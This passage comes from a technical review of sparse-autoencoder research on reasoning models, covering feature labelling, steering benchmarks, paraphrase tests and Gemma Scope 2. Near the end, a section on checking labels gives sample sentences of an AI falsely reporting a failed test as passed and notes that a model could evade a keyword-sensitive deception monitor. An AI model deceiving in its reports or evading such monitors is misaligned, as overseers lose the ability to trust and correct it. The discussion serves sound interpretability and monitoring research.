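For each of the 200 features, the team read passages that activated it and looked at which words it made more likely. A feature passed if the same concept was reliably present whenever it was active, it appeared across different kinds of reasoning task, and the words it promoted made sense for reasoning. Forty-six features passed, and the team sorted their behaviour into uncertainty, exploration (considering other possibilities) and reflection (going back over earlier steps). In the first preprint, 30 of 100 candidates had passed.

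All the passages came from OpenThoughts-114k, so they don't show what these features do in other text, such as a novel or an email. The test therefore can't distinguish a feature for doubt in general from one for doubt about a calculation.

For the automatic check, the team used steering instead of passages, raising and lowering each feature while the model answered 30 problems. They asked GPT-4o to describe how the responses changed, then grouped the descriptions. Most features fell into groups such as "reasoning depth and thoroughness" or "self-correction and backtracking", and five were put in a mixed group. Galichin and colleagues treat this as evidence that the features cause reasoning behaviour, but they report no comparison with randomly chosen features. GPT-4o might well describe any change in a long mathematical trace as a change in thoroughness.

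The two checks also don't always agree. The team read feature 61104 as uncertainty from its passages, while GPT-4o put it in a group for adding analogies and trade-offs. The team labeled feature 46691 as reflection, and GPT-4o labeled it "edge case and constraint handling". The labels may describe different sides of one feature, since the situation in which a feature is active need not match the effect of amplifying it. The extended version's table of groups lists 51 different features, five more than passed the manual check. Four of them appear in the same group in the first preprint, so they are probably left over from the earlier dictionary.

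### Steering on benchmarks

To test whether the features improve reasoning, the team amplified them one at a time while the model solved problems. It set the steering strength to twice the feature's highest value on a sample of traces. It first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four.

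The nine best features then went on to all three benchmarks, together with feature 3942, which had shortened the responses at little cost. The third benchmark, GPQA Diamond, consists of difficult science questions. The published results cover seven of the ten features. Accuracy is that of a majority vote over four responses, and length is the average trace length in thousands of tokens:

| Amplified feature | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, GPQA Diamond | Length, AIME 2024 | Length, MATH-500 | Length, GPQA Diamond |
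|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

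Steering with six of the seven features beat the unsteered model on every benchmark, and five made the traces longer on all three. The abstract reports a gain of 2.2 points together with traces that are 20.5% longer, but these MATH-500 results come from two different features, 4395 and 16778. Feature 61104 gave by far the largest gain on AIME with slightly shorter traces than normal, so longer thinking can't explain that gain.

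The accuracy gains are small in absolute terms. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so four of the seven features added only one correct answer each, and feature 61104 added four. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the team had chosen the features for their scores on the same 500 problems. AIME and GPQA are a fairer test because they were not used to choose the features, but all the features share one baseline, and a baseline score that was low by chance would inflate every gain.

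The first preprint gives some reason to suspect this. Galichin and colleagues reported there that the unsteered model scored 54.0% on GPQA Diamond, as high as the best steered result in the published paper. That figure was for single attempts, which usually score lower than a majority vote, so it should have been lower than the published majority-vote results. The preprint's steering results were also more mixed. All four features lengthened the traces on every benchmark, by up to 29%, but three of them lowered accuracy on GPQA. Together, the two versions give better evidence that steering lengthens traces than that it improves accuracy. Neither version's benchmark table includes random features amplified to the same degree as a control.

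### Are the features absent from the base model?

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether reasoning training creates these features or the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, already has them. They trained a dictionary on the base model with ordinary web text, then continued training it in stages, changing the model, the text or both. At each stage, they counted a reasoning feature as present if some feature in the new dictionary pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

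| Final model and text | Top 200 by ReasonScore | 46 checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, web text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, web text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning data | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning model and reasoning data, text changed first | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning model and reasoning data, model changed first | 73% | 51% |

The team concludes that most of the features emerge only after reasoning training. In the second row, a dictionary trained on web text contains none of the 46 features, even though the team found them in the reasoning model. A dictionary that lacks a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it too. Comparing the third row with the last two is more informative, because the text is the same and the model differs.

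That gap is large, but it concerns directions. The team acknowledges that if fine-tuning rotated a direction the base model already used for doubt, the method would count the feature as absent from the base model. Even with the right model and the right text, at least 40% of the hand-checked features did not reappear, so the method misses many features that are present.

A comparison based on when features are active would be less sensitive to rotation. The extended version uses one to compare layers of the reasoning model. In layer 15, 39.5% of the top 200 features had a close match, compared with 24.0% of random features. In layer 23, the figures were 60.5% and 31.0%. Galichin and colleagues didn't apply this method to the base model, but they trained a dictionary on a second reasoning model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and found features that respond to similar passages. They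 report no steering results for these features.

### Smaller public dictionaries

Other dictionaries for the distilled models come with less documentation. The Hugging Face account qresearch offers an SAE for the same model and layer (19). The SAE was trained only on LMSYS-Chat-1M and ended with 93 active features per token. The weights come with a permissive Apache licence and a demo notebook, but the model card gives neither a reconstruction error nor any feature labels. Because the model and layer match, comparing this dictionary with the one by Galichin and colleagues could give a rough idea of what a dictionary gains from having reasoning traces in its training text. Judging by the web-text result above, a chat-only dictionary probably lacks many of the 46 features.

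Llama Scope R1, which Neuronpedia hosts, covers layer 15 of this model. Feature numbers are specific to each dictionary, so feature 4395 in one is unrelated to feature 4395 in another.

A k-sparse (Top-k) dictionary exists for the smallest distilled model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. An exploratory project ran it on 32 school-level word problems with k = 32. A few features at layer 10 activated most strongly on words typical of reasoning traces, and one of them was among the top features for 28 of the 32 problems. Activations on the special tokens at the start of the prompt were so strong that they hid everything else until the author left the prompt out. The project did not include steering or a statistical test. Other researchers have used SAEs to transfer reasoning ability between small related models, which is a separate question from labelling features.

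### Choosing features by their effect on the output

ReasonScore finds features that are active near certain words, but such features may have little influence on what the model does next. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, selected features by their effect instead. They trained Top-k dictionaries with 65,536 features and k = 50 on the last layer of Qwen3-8B and of the same distilled Llama model. They wanted to control five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying an answer by another method, and reasoning from a hypothesis.

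They first drew a few keywords for each strategy from 50 hand-picked passages. The keywords for backtracking included "earlier" and "previous". They then multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, to find the ten tokens whose scores the feature raises most. They kept a feature as a candidate if at least two of those tokens were keywords and the effect was strong enough. This left 143 features for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen3-8B.

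The team then steered with each remaining feature on 50 partly finished responses. GPT-4o compared 512 tokens of steered and unsteered text and judged whether the strategy appeared more often in the steered version. The team selected the feature with the highest success rate. To set the steering strength, they started high and reduced it until the model stopped repeating itself.

On 200 new responses per benchmark, with a majority vote of three language models as judge, the average success rates over both models and all five strategies were:

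| Method | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the keywords' scores directly | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting a written instruction into the trace | 43% | 51% |
| Steering with a difference between average activations | 62% | 72% |
| Steering with the selected SAE feature | 76% | 87% |

The advantage remained when Fang and colleagues removed GPT-4o, which had helped choose the features, and required the other two judges to agree. Human annotators agreed with the judges in 82% of cases. The weakest result was for hypothesis reasoning in the Llama model on AIME, at 41%.

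They also ran ReasonScore on their own dictionaries, using it to select the same number of features. In the Llama model, 33% of the selected features could control a strategy, compared with 61% for the keyword-effect method. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 27% and 52%. This supports their argument that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. However, the comparison didn't test ReasonScore at layer 19, where Galichin and colleagues used it, and it measured success by the kind of control the newer method was designed to find.

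Because the steering was applied at the last layer, no later layer processes the change, and adding a fixed direction works almost like adding a fixed list of bonuses and penalties for every token in the vocabulary. The model then reads its own altered text and continues from it. The feature may therefore beat direct keyword boosting because its list is broader and better balanced, without the steering having reached any internal mechanism that selects strategies. In one example, boosting made the model write "another" and go on trying new values as before, while the feature led it to propose a different approach. But Fang and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B at other layers and found strong control beyond layer 20, where several layers still follow, so the method doesn't depend entirely on directly changing token scores.

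The team then tried to correct wrong answers by adding "wait" to the end of each failed trace and steering the continuation, with a small trained network choosing among 15 features. The distilled Llama model corrected 33% of its errors on MATH-500, compared with 21% with "wait" alone. On AIME 2025 the figures were 6% and 1%, and on GPQA 12% and 6%. Across both models, the average advantage of steering was seven percentage points. These are correction rates among answers already known to be wrong, although the abstract calls the result an accuracy improvement. A user would not know which answers to steer, and steering could also spoil correct ones. Some of the gain may come from the network that chooses the features, since the team trained it on thousands of problems with known outcomes.

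A small experiment in the opposite direction, subtracting the verification feature in the Llama model, is more relevant to suppressing unwanted behaviour. On AIME 2024, the model checked its work by another method 9 times per response instead of 13, and its traces shortened from 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem.

### Comparing thinking with no thinking

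Cheng and colleagues, whose suppression experiment raised the possibility of compensation, ranked features by total activation, without a word list. They trained two dictionaries of 65,536 features for their distilled Qwen model, one on mathematical reasoning traces and the other on answers that the model gave with an empty trace.

The 20 most active features differed between the two modes. Their average strength was about 9.0 with thinking and 11.7 without it, and their maximum was about 75 with thinking and 60 without it. On easy problems, mathematical symbols made up 15.6% of the tokens that activated these features with thinking and 22.3% without it. With thinking, feature 4416 accounted for 82% of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all of them on hard ones. Without thinking, the leading feature's share rose from 37% on easy problems to 100% on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues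 conclude that thinking relies on a few intense features regardless of difficulty, while direct answering uses a broader set that adapts to the problem.

The design can't fully support that conclusion. The two dictionaries were trained on different text, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes, so their activation strengths aren't on a common scale. Both end training with exactly 20 active features per token, so neither mode can be sparser by that measure. A feature with a large scale will also dominate any list of the strongest activations. Running both kinds of text through one dictionary would remove most of these problems.

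The results for all three suppressed features help to distinguish compensation from general damage:

| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" or "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of words | −63% | −37% | −42% |
| Responses that still put the answer in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |

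Cheng and colleagues interpret feature 4416 as monitoring the reasoning process because it activates strongly on phrases like "let's see" and on remarks that an approach isn't working. It also activates strongly on digits in the middle of a calculation. Suppressing it reduced the self-monitoring phrases, as expected. But the output grew longer whichever of the three features the team suppressed, and the model nearly always lost its final answer format, which suggests that suppression damages the model more generally. Suppressing equally active features with no apparent connection to reasoning would show how much of the effect is specific to these three.

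## Testing whether "reasoning features" represent reasoning

None of the studies in the previous section checked whether a feature stays active when the same reasoning is worded differently, or stays off when the same words appear without reasoning. George Ma and colleagues ran both checks in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, presented at ICML 2026. They used public dictionaries for six models. The only reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for which they used Galichin and colleagues' layer 19 dictionary. The others were Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma 2 models, and two Gemma 3 chat models with dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2.

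### Three criteria

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets all of these criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not activate on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning traces, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** its activity stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in another tone, vocabulary or style without changing the logic.

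A feature that detects the word "wait" can meet the first criterion but fails the other two. It might still do well in a steering experiment, because amplifying it makes the model write "wait", and a model that has just written "wait" often then checks its work. The team therefore doesn't accept steering results as evidence of what a feature represents.

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a feature can change a reasoning strategy from what it means and from whether it belongs to the computation. The three criteria address only what a feature means, because they depend only on which texts activate it.

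### How the tests work

The first stage is contrastive selection. The reasoning text came from two datasets: s1K-1.1, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with traces by R1 and Google's Gemini, and General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large general collection. The team took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest strength in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

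d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / s

Here, s is the pooled standard deviation. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates.

The second stage is token injection. For each candidate feature, the team found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or replacing random words. They then computed d again, comparing texts with and without the inserted tokens, and classified the feature by its largest effect across the eight methods. They called a feature "context-dependent" if that effect was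 below 0.2 or not statistically significant.

Context-dependent features went on to the third stage, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to find counterexamples. It saw the passages and tokens that activated a feature most, proposed what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of test:

- A false positive is text without reasoning on which the feature reaches more than half of its highest strength on reasoning text.
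- A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning passage on which the feature stays below 5% of that highest strength.

Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid examples of each. It then classified the feature based on all the evidence.

### No feature passed

Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, which cover the Gemma 3 models and the distilled R1 model, injected tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features if small effects are counted, and between 23% and 66% if only large effects are. Across all 22 configurations, the range including small effects is 43% to 96%.

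The injected tokens don't always raise a feature to the level it reaches on reasoning text. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, average feature strength rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very strong features probably account for most of the match between the averages.

In the main configurations, 364 candidates were context-dependent. Gemini examined 248 of them and judged none genuine. The other configurations added 126 features, again with no genuine ones.

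For the distilled R1 model, the injection results can be set beside those for its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates fell into each class:

| Model and reasoning text | Large effect | Medium effect | Small effect | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, General Inquiry | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
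| Llama-3.1-8B, s1K | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, General Inquiry | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |

Injected tokens activated 77% of the distilled model's candidate features on s1K and 59% on General Inquiry, compared with 83% and 67% for the base model. The two dictionaries differ in layer, size and training text, so this gap doesn't show that reasoning training made features less dependent on particular words.

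Gemini examined 20 of the distilled model's context-dependent features from each dataset and classified none as genuine reasoning features. It rated its confidence as high for 19 of the 20 from General Inquiry but only 14 of the 20 from s1K, the lowest share in any main configuration. The other six s1K features would be a good place to look for one that tracks more than wording.

These candidates may differ from the features that Galichin and colleagues proposed, because Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. They don't report how many of the 46 hand-checked features were among their candidates. Testing those 46 directly would take little compute, since a whole configuration took about three hours on one GPU.

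### What the counterexamples look like

The paper documents the counterexamples in detail for one configuration, Gemma 3 4B at layer 22 with General Inquiry. One clear case is feature 4010, which responds to the phrase "First, I need to". It activated as strongly on a text about wiping a table as on a plan for solving a problem. When Gemini rewrote an arithmetic problem about marbles without the phrase, the feature was no longer active.

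Other counterexamples are less convincing. One "non-reasoning" text for feature 14872 describes someone working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Many readers would call that reasoning. For feature 491, the original passage plans an answer about the ethics of AI, and the paraphrase states where ethical risks are greatest. The paraphrase removes the planning as well as the wording, so even a feature that does represent planning should be inactive on it.

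The two datasets also yielded largely different features. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 candidates shared between 11 and 32 features. Features that appear in only one list may reflect that dataset's style or subject matter, since a general reasoning feature should appear in both.

### The steering results

In a small additional experiment, the team steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features from s1K, each at twice its highest strength:

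| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes in the abstract, and as "minimal changes or degradations" later on. Only the results for feature 578 were minimal changes. Amplifying feature 1053 reduced the model's GPQA score by nearly two thirds, to 13.6%. Random guessing would score about 25% because each question has four options, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

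The experiment used a single strength and no randomly chosen features, so it can't distinguish a specific effect on reasoning from general damage. It also used a different model from the one Galichin and colleagues used, so it neither confirms nor refutes their steering gains.

### Why sparsity might favour cue words

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why a dictionary might represent a cue word better than the reasoning around it. Suppose that an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

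h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue, such as "wait", that is the same in every trace. The random vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over n directions that are perpendicular to v₁ and to each other.

In the best case, the dictionary has exactly one feature for each of these directions, and feature strengths can be negative as well as positive. Because the directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty, with weight λ, acts on each strength separately. As in the earlier worked example, it moves each strength towards zero by λ/2, and any strength within λ/2 of zero becomes zero.

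The cue is one large value, so it survives with a small loss. The rest of the activation consists of n small values with a typical size of b/√n. As n grows, each value gets smaller, and more of them fall below the cut-off. The theorem puts an upper limit on the expected energy (the sum of squares) that remains:

energy kept ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With λ = 0.4 and b = 1, the cut-off is 0.2. For n = 25, u is 1 and the limit is 0.798 × 0.607, or about 48%. For n = 100, u is 2 and the limit is 0.798 × 0.135 / 2, or about 5%. An exact formula from the proof gives even lower values:

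| Part of the activation | Typical size in each direction | Upper limit on energy kept | Exact energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue with a = 1 | 1.0 | – | 64% |
| Reasoning spread over 25 directions | 0.2 | 48% | 15% |
| Reasoning spread over 100 directions | 0.1 | 5% | 1% |

The reasoning part has the same total energy in both rows. Only the spread of that energy differs, and this difference is enough to remove almost all of the reasoning part from the dictionary's output.

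A second theorem, for Top-k dictionaries, limits the share of energy kept to (k/n)(2 ln(2n) + 2), where k is the number of active features. For k = 50, a common setting, this limit stays above 100% until n reaches about 850, so the theorem constrains such a dictionary only if reasoning varies along many hundreds of directions.

Both theorems assume that the cue is the only thing different pieces of reasoning have in common. But a model might have a single direction for "the last step was wrong", whatever words express it. Sparsity would preserve that direction as easily as one for "wait". The theorems show what happens if reasoning is diffuse, but they don't show that it is. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how dictionaries learn.

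### How far the negative result reaches

The 64-token limit is the most serious restriction, because reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens. According to the dataset descriptions, the team truncated the texts, which would leave mostly the openings, where a model restates the task and announces a plan. Backtracking usually comes later. The many features for phrases like "First, I need to" are what we would expect from such a sample.

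The models also processed each trace without the question it answers, and a different model had usually written the trace. A feature that tracks progress on a particular problem would therefore have had little to respond to.

The third stage has no positive control, because the team didn't apply it to features with well-established meanings, such as one for a language or a topic. Three successes of each kind, out of as many as 50 attempts, can be enough to reject a feature, and we don't know how many ordinary features would pass the same test. The same language model also wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict. The injection stage lacks a control too, since the team didn't insert unrelated words for comparison.

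Finally, the criteria are strict enough that a feature fails if it responds to both a cue and the reasoning behind it, although such a feature could still be informative. The paper acknowledges this, and also says that its results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features.

The injection results are stronger evidence than the zero-out-of-248 result. They show that contrastive selection mostly finds features that a few words can activate, at least at the start of a trace. A high Cohen's d alone therefore doesn't justify calling a feature a reasoning feature.

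### Could reasoning be spread out?

A group of features might represent reasoning even if no single feature does. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took a small set of features from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and inserted them into runs in which it answered directly. This affected the answers. However, they used two small Pythia models, the larger with 2.8 billion parameters, and neither is a reasoning model.

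The unit of text may matter as much as the number of features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of dictionary on the same text for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a base model. Two used single tokens, as most public dictionaries do, and three used the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, they chose one feature per dictionary and fixed a detection threshold. They then tested each feature on passages that contained the reasoning without its usual words, and on passages that contained those words without the reasoning.

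The best passage-level feature detected 66% of cases of backtracking without the usual words, while the token-level features detected under 5%. This supports the finding that ordinary dictionaries depend heavily on wording, but also shows that a single passage-level feature can do much better. Averaging over a long passage probably helps because one "wait" contributes little to the average, while a change of plan affects many tokens.

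The results across all five kinds of reasoning are weaker. Wang and colleagues average how often a feature detects reasoning when the words are absent and how often it stays inactive when the words appear without reasoning. A feature that is never active would score 50%. The two token-level dictionaries scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of one passage-level design scored between 59% and 64%. A passage-level feature also can't show which token marks the change of plan.

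*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses one list of features for each reasoning step. In its case studies, changing features shared by several steps altered the wording, while swapping features unique to a step altered the order of operations or the approach. Critics of token-level features would want this separation, but the evidence for it comes from a few selected examples.

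Steering experiments seem to suggest that these features do represent reasoning, since one feature can have a large effect. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B with a single feature, at the first generated token only, matched or exceeded the accuracy of a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, with much less text. But since steering at one token can't carry out a calculation, it more likely switches the model into a way of answering it already has. That would explain why steering added little when the prompt already asked for reasoning.

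*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering Gemma 2 9B with a difference between average activations reached 58.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by consistently making the model write "First". In the study's tests on Gemma 2 2B, a single SAE feature worked better than the average difference, scoring 18.9% against 13.0%. Neither result shows that the direction used for steering represents reasoning.

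### Do the cue words themselves matter?

Another reply is that cues and reasoning can't be separated so sharply. Each token a reasoning model generates becomes input for the next ones, so a "wait" can change what follows. A feature that produces the word would then contribute to the reasoning, even if it fails every paraphrase test.

Researchers have tested this by preventing models from writing such words, with conflicting results. When Galichin and colleagues blocked ten of them, accuracy on AIME fell by more than half. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) identified "thinking tokens" at points where the activation carries the most information about the correct answer. Suppressing them significantly reduced accuracy on mathematics, while suppressing other tokens had little effect.

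*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found the opposite. It lowered the scores of eight words and phrases, six of which are also on Galichin's list. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) banned common reflection words outright and reported acceptable performance with fewer tokens.

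These experiments differ in their models, word lists and problems, and in whether they forbid a word or only discourage it. AIME is harder than MATH-500, so the words may matter most when a first attempt is likely to fail. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found stable accuracy at every difficulty level within MATH-500, which counts against a simple effect of difficulty. The words seem to matter only in some settings, and we can't yet predict which.

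The same word can also serve different purposes, and a feature that detects only the word would not distinguish them. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the word tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while after it, the word usually introduces a check of an answer the model has already reached.

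Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that features capture more than the word "wait". In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, they examined activations just before the word and found a small set of features that make it more or less likely. Intervening on many of these features led to different kinds of reasoning, including starting again, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. Since the features act before the word appears, they can't simply be detecting it. They could still depend on the phrasing that leads up to it, so they need paraphrase tests too.

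### What to check before trusting a label

Wrong labels also occur for behaviours that matter directly to safety. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) used a Goodfire dictionary to study sycophancy, here meaning a model's tendency to give in to pressure from others who assert a wrong answer. Of its 31 labelled features, between four and eight tracked the answer letter or the subject matter instead of the labelled concept. The paper attributes this to the dictionary rather than the labelling method. Whatever the cause, an auditor who relied on the labels would be wrong about 13% to 26% of these features.

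The most useful check is to vary the words and the behaviour independently, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend for reasoning. For a feature labelled "deception", a researcher could start with sentences like these:

| | Usual words present | Usual words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | "I'll pretend the test passed and keep the failure secret." | "The test failed. I'll report a pass." |
| No deception | "The children pretend that the secret ingredient is magic." | "The test failed. I'll report a failure." |

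A feature for deception should be active in the top row and inactive in the bottom row. If it is active in the left column instead, it detects vocabulary. The right column is the hardest test, because the two texts differ by only a few words. A real evaluation needs many examples of each kind, from a person or model that didn't help write the label. It should also compare the feature with a simple keyword search, because a feature that does no better adds little.

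The test texts should resemble the text on which the researcher will use the feature. For a reasoning model, this means full traces that the model wrote itself, with the question included. Multiple-choice tests also need checks for format-related confounds. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) screens features for four of these, including dependence on the option letter, before testing whether the features influence answers.

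Steering experiments need a control that amplifies randomly chosen features to a comparable degree. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has a usable design, which compares one conversational feature with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each random feature on 16 problems.

Steering tests also depend on how the output is interpreted. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a panel of five language models classified the effect of a random control feature as "confusion" in six of seven cases, because steering had made the text incoherent. A similar mistake could lead researchers to conclude that a feature represents uncertainty when steering it merely damages the model's output.

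A failed check matters more for some uses than for others. A feature that responds to wording can still help an auditor find passages worth reading. It is much riskier in a monitor that treats low activity as a sign of safety, because a model could deceive in words that the feature doesn't detect. For such a monitor, the most important measure is how often the feature detects deception that doesn't use the usual words.

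## Gemma Scope 2: dictionaries retrained for the chat version of a model

Two of the models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* were chat versions of Gemma 3, with dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. Gemma 3 writes out its reasoning when prompted, but it is not strictly a reasoning model because Google did not train it to produce a long trace before it answers. The release is still relevant to reasoning models because DeepMind made the chat dictionaries by further training the pretrained models' dictionaries on the chat models' own replies. A group with a dictionary for a base model could do the same for a reasoning model derived from it, instead of using the old dictionary unchanged or training a new one from scratch.

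### What the release contains

The release covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and chat versions. In each layer, DeepMind trained SAEs at three places: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. It also trained transcoders for every layer, with and without a skip connection. This is a plain linear map from input to output that handles the simple part of the layer's work, so that the features can cover the rest. The contents, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list them in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, are:

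| Type | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers | Number of features | Target for active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders, basic set | all five | every layer | 16,000 or 262,000 | 10 or 100 |
| SAEs, wider choice | all five | four, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% depth | 16,000 to 262,000, and 1 million for the residual stream | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Transcoders, wider choice | all five | the same four | 16,000 to 262,000 | 10, 50 or 150 |
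| Crosscoders | all five | the same four together | 65,000 to 1 million | 50 or 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B | all layers together | 262,000 or 524,000 | 50 or 150 |

The basic set alone has 20 dictionaries for each layer of each model. According to Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs from the four selected layers for finding or steering a behaviour, with 262,000 features and 30 to 60 active per token.

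Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether the chat models have crosscoders. The *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model mentions crosscoders only for base models, but it also lists a crosscoder folder, and according to the technical paper, everything in its table has a chat variant. The card also lists a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although the paper includes these only for the two smallest sizes. Anyone planning to compare base and chat models would need to check the actual files.

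A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers, so a concept that several layers build up can be one feature instead of several. Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features lead to the model's next token. In one example prompt on the 1B chat model, McDougall and colleagues found that the cross-layer version needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence. However, its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, so researchers have to use a separate transcoder for each layer to trace computation in the 27B model, where the more complex behaviour is likely to be.

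### Matryoshka training

DeepMind trained the SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, which addresses feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 features, one feature was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

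A fraud feature with a gap like this could miss a common type of fraud, and its top passages would not show the gap.

Sparsity causes absorption. Let p be the direction for female names and c a perpendicular direction for whatever is specific to "Lily", both of length 1, so that the activation on "Lily" is p + c. A dictionary can represent this in two ways:

| On the token "Lily" | With absorption | Without absorption |
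|---|---|---|
| General feature (direction p) | off | on |
| "Lily" feature | on, pointing along p + c | on, pointing along c |
| Active features | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error with both features available | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with the general feature alone | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training takes no account of the last row. It prefers absorption, because this gives the same error with one active feature fewer. Matryoshka training puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first m of them to rebuild the activation without the others, for several values of m:

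L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the approximation from the first m features. If the general feature comes early in the order, absorption now adds 1 to the squared error, so training keeps the feature on unless the penalty for one more active feature exceeds 1.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features, using values of m from 2,048 up to the full number. They measured absorption by checking whether a feature for words that begin with a certain letter misses some of those words. With 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The share of variance explained fell only from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

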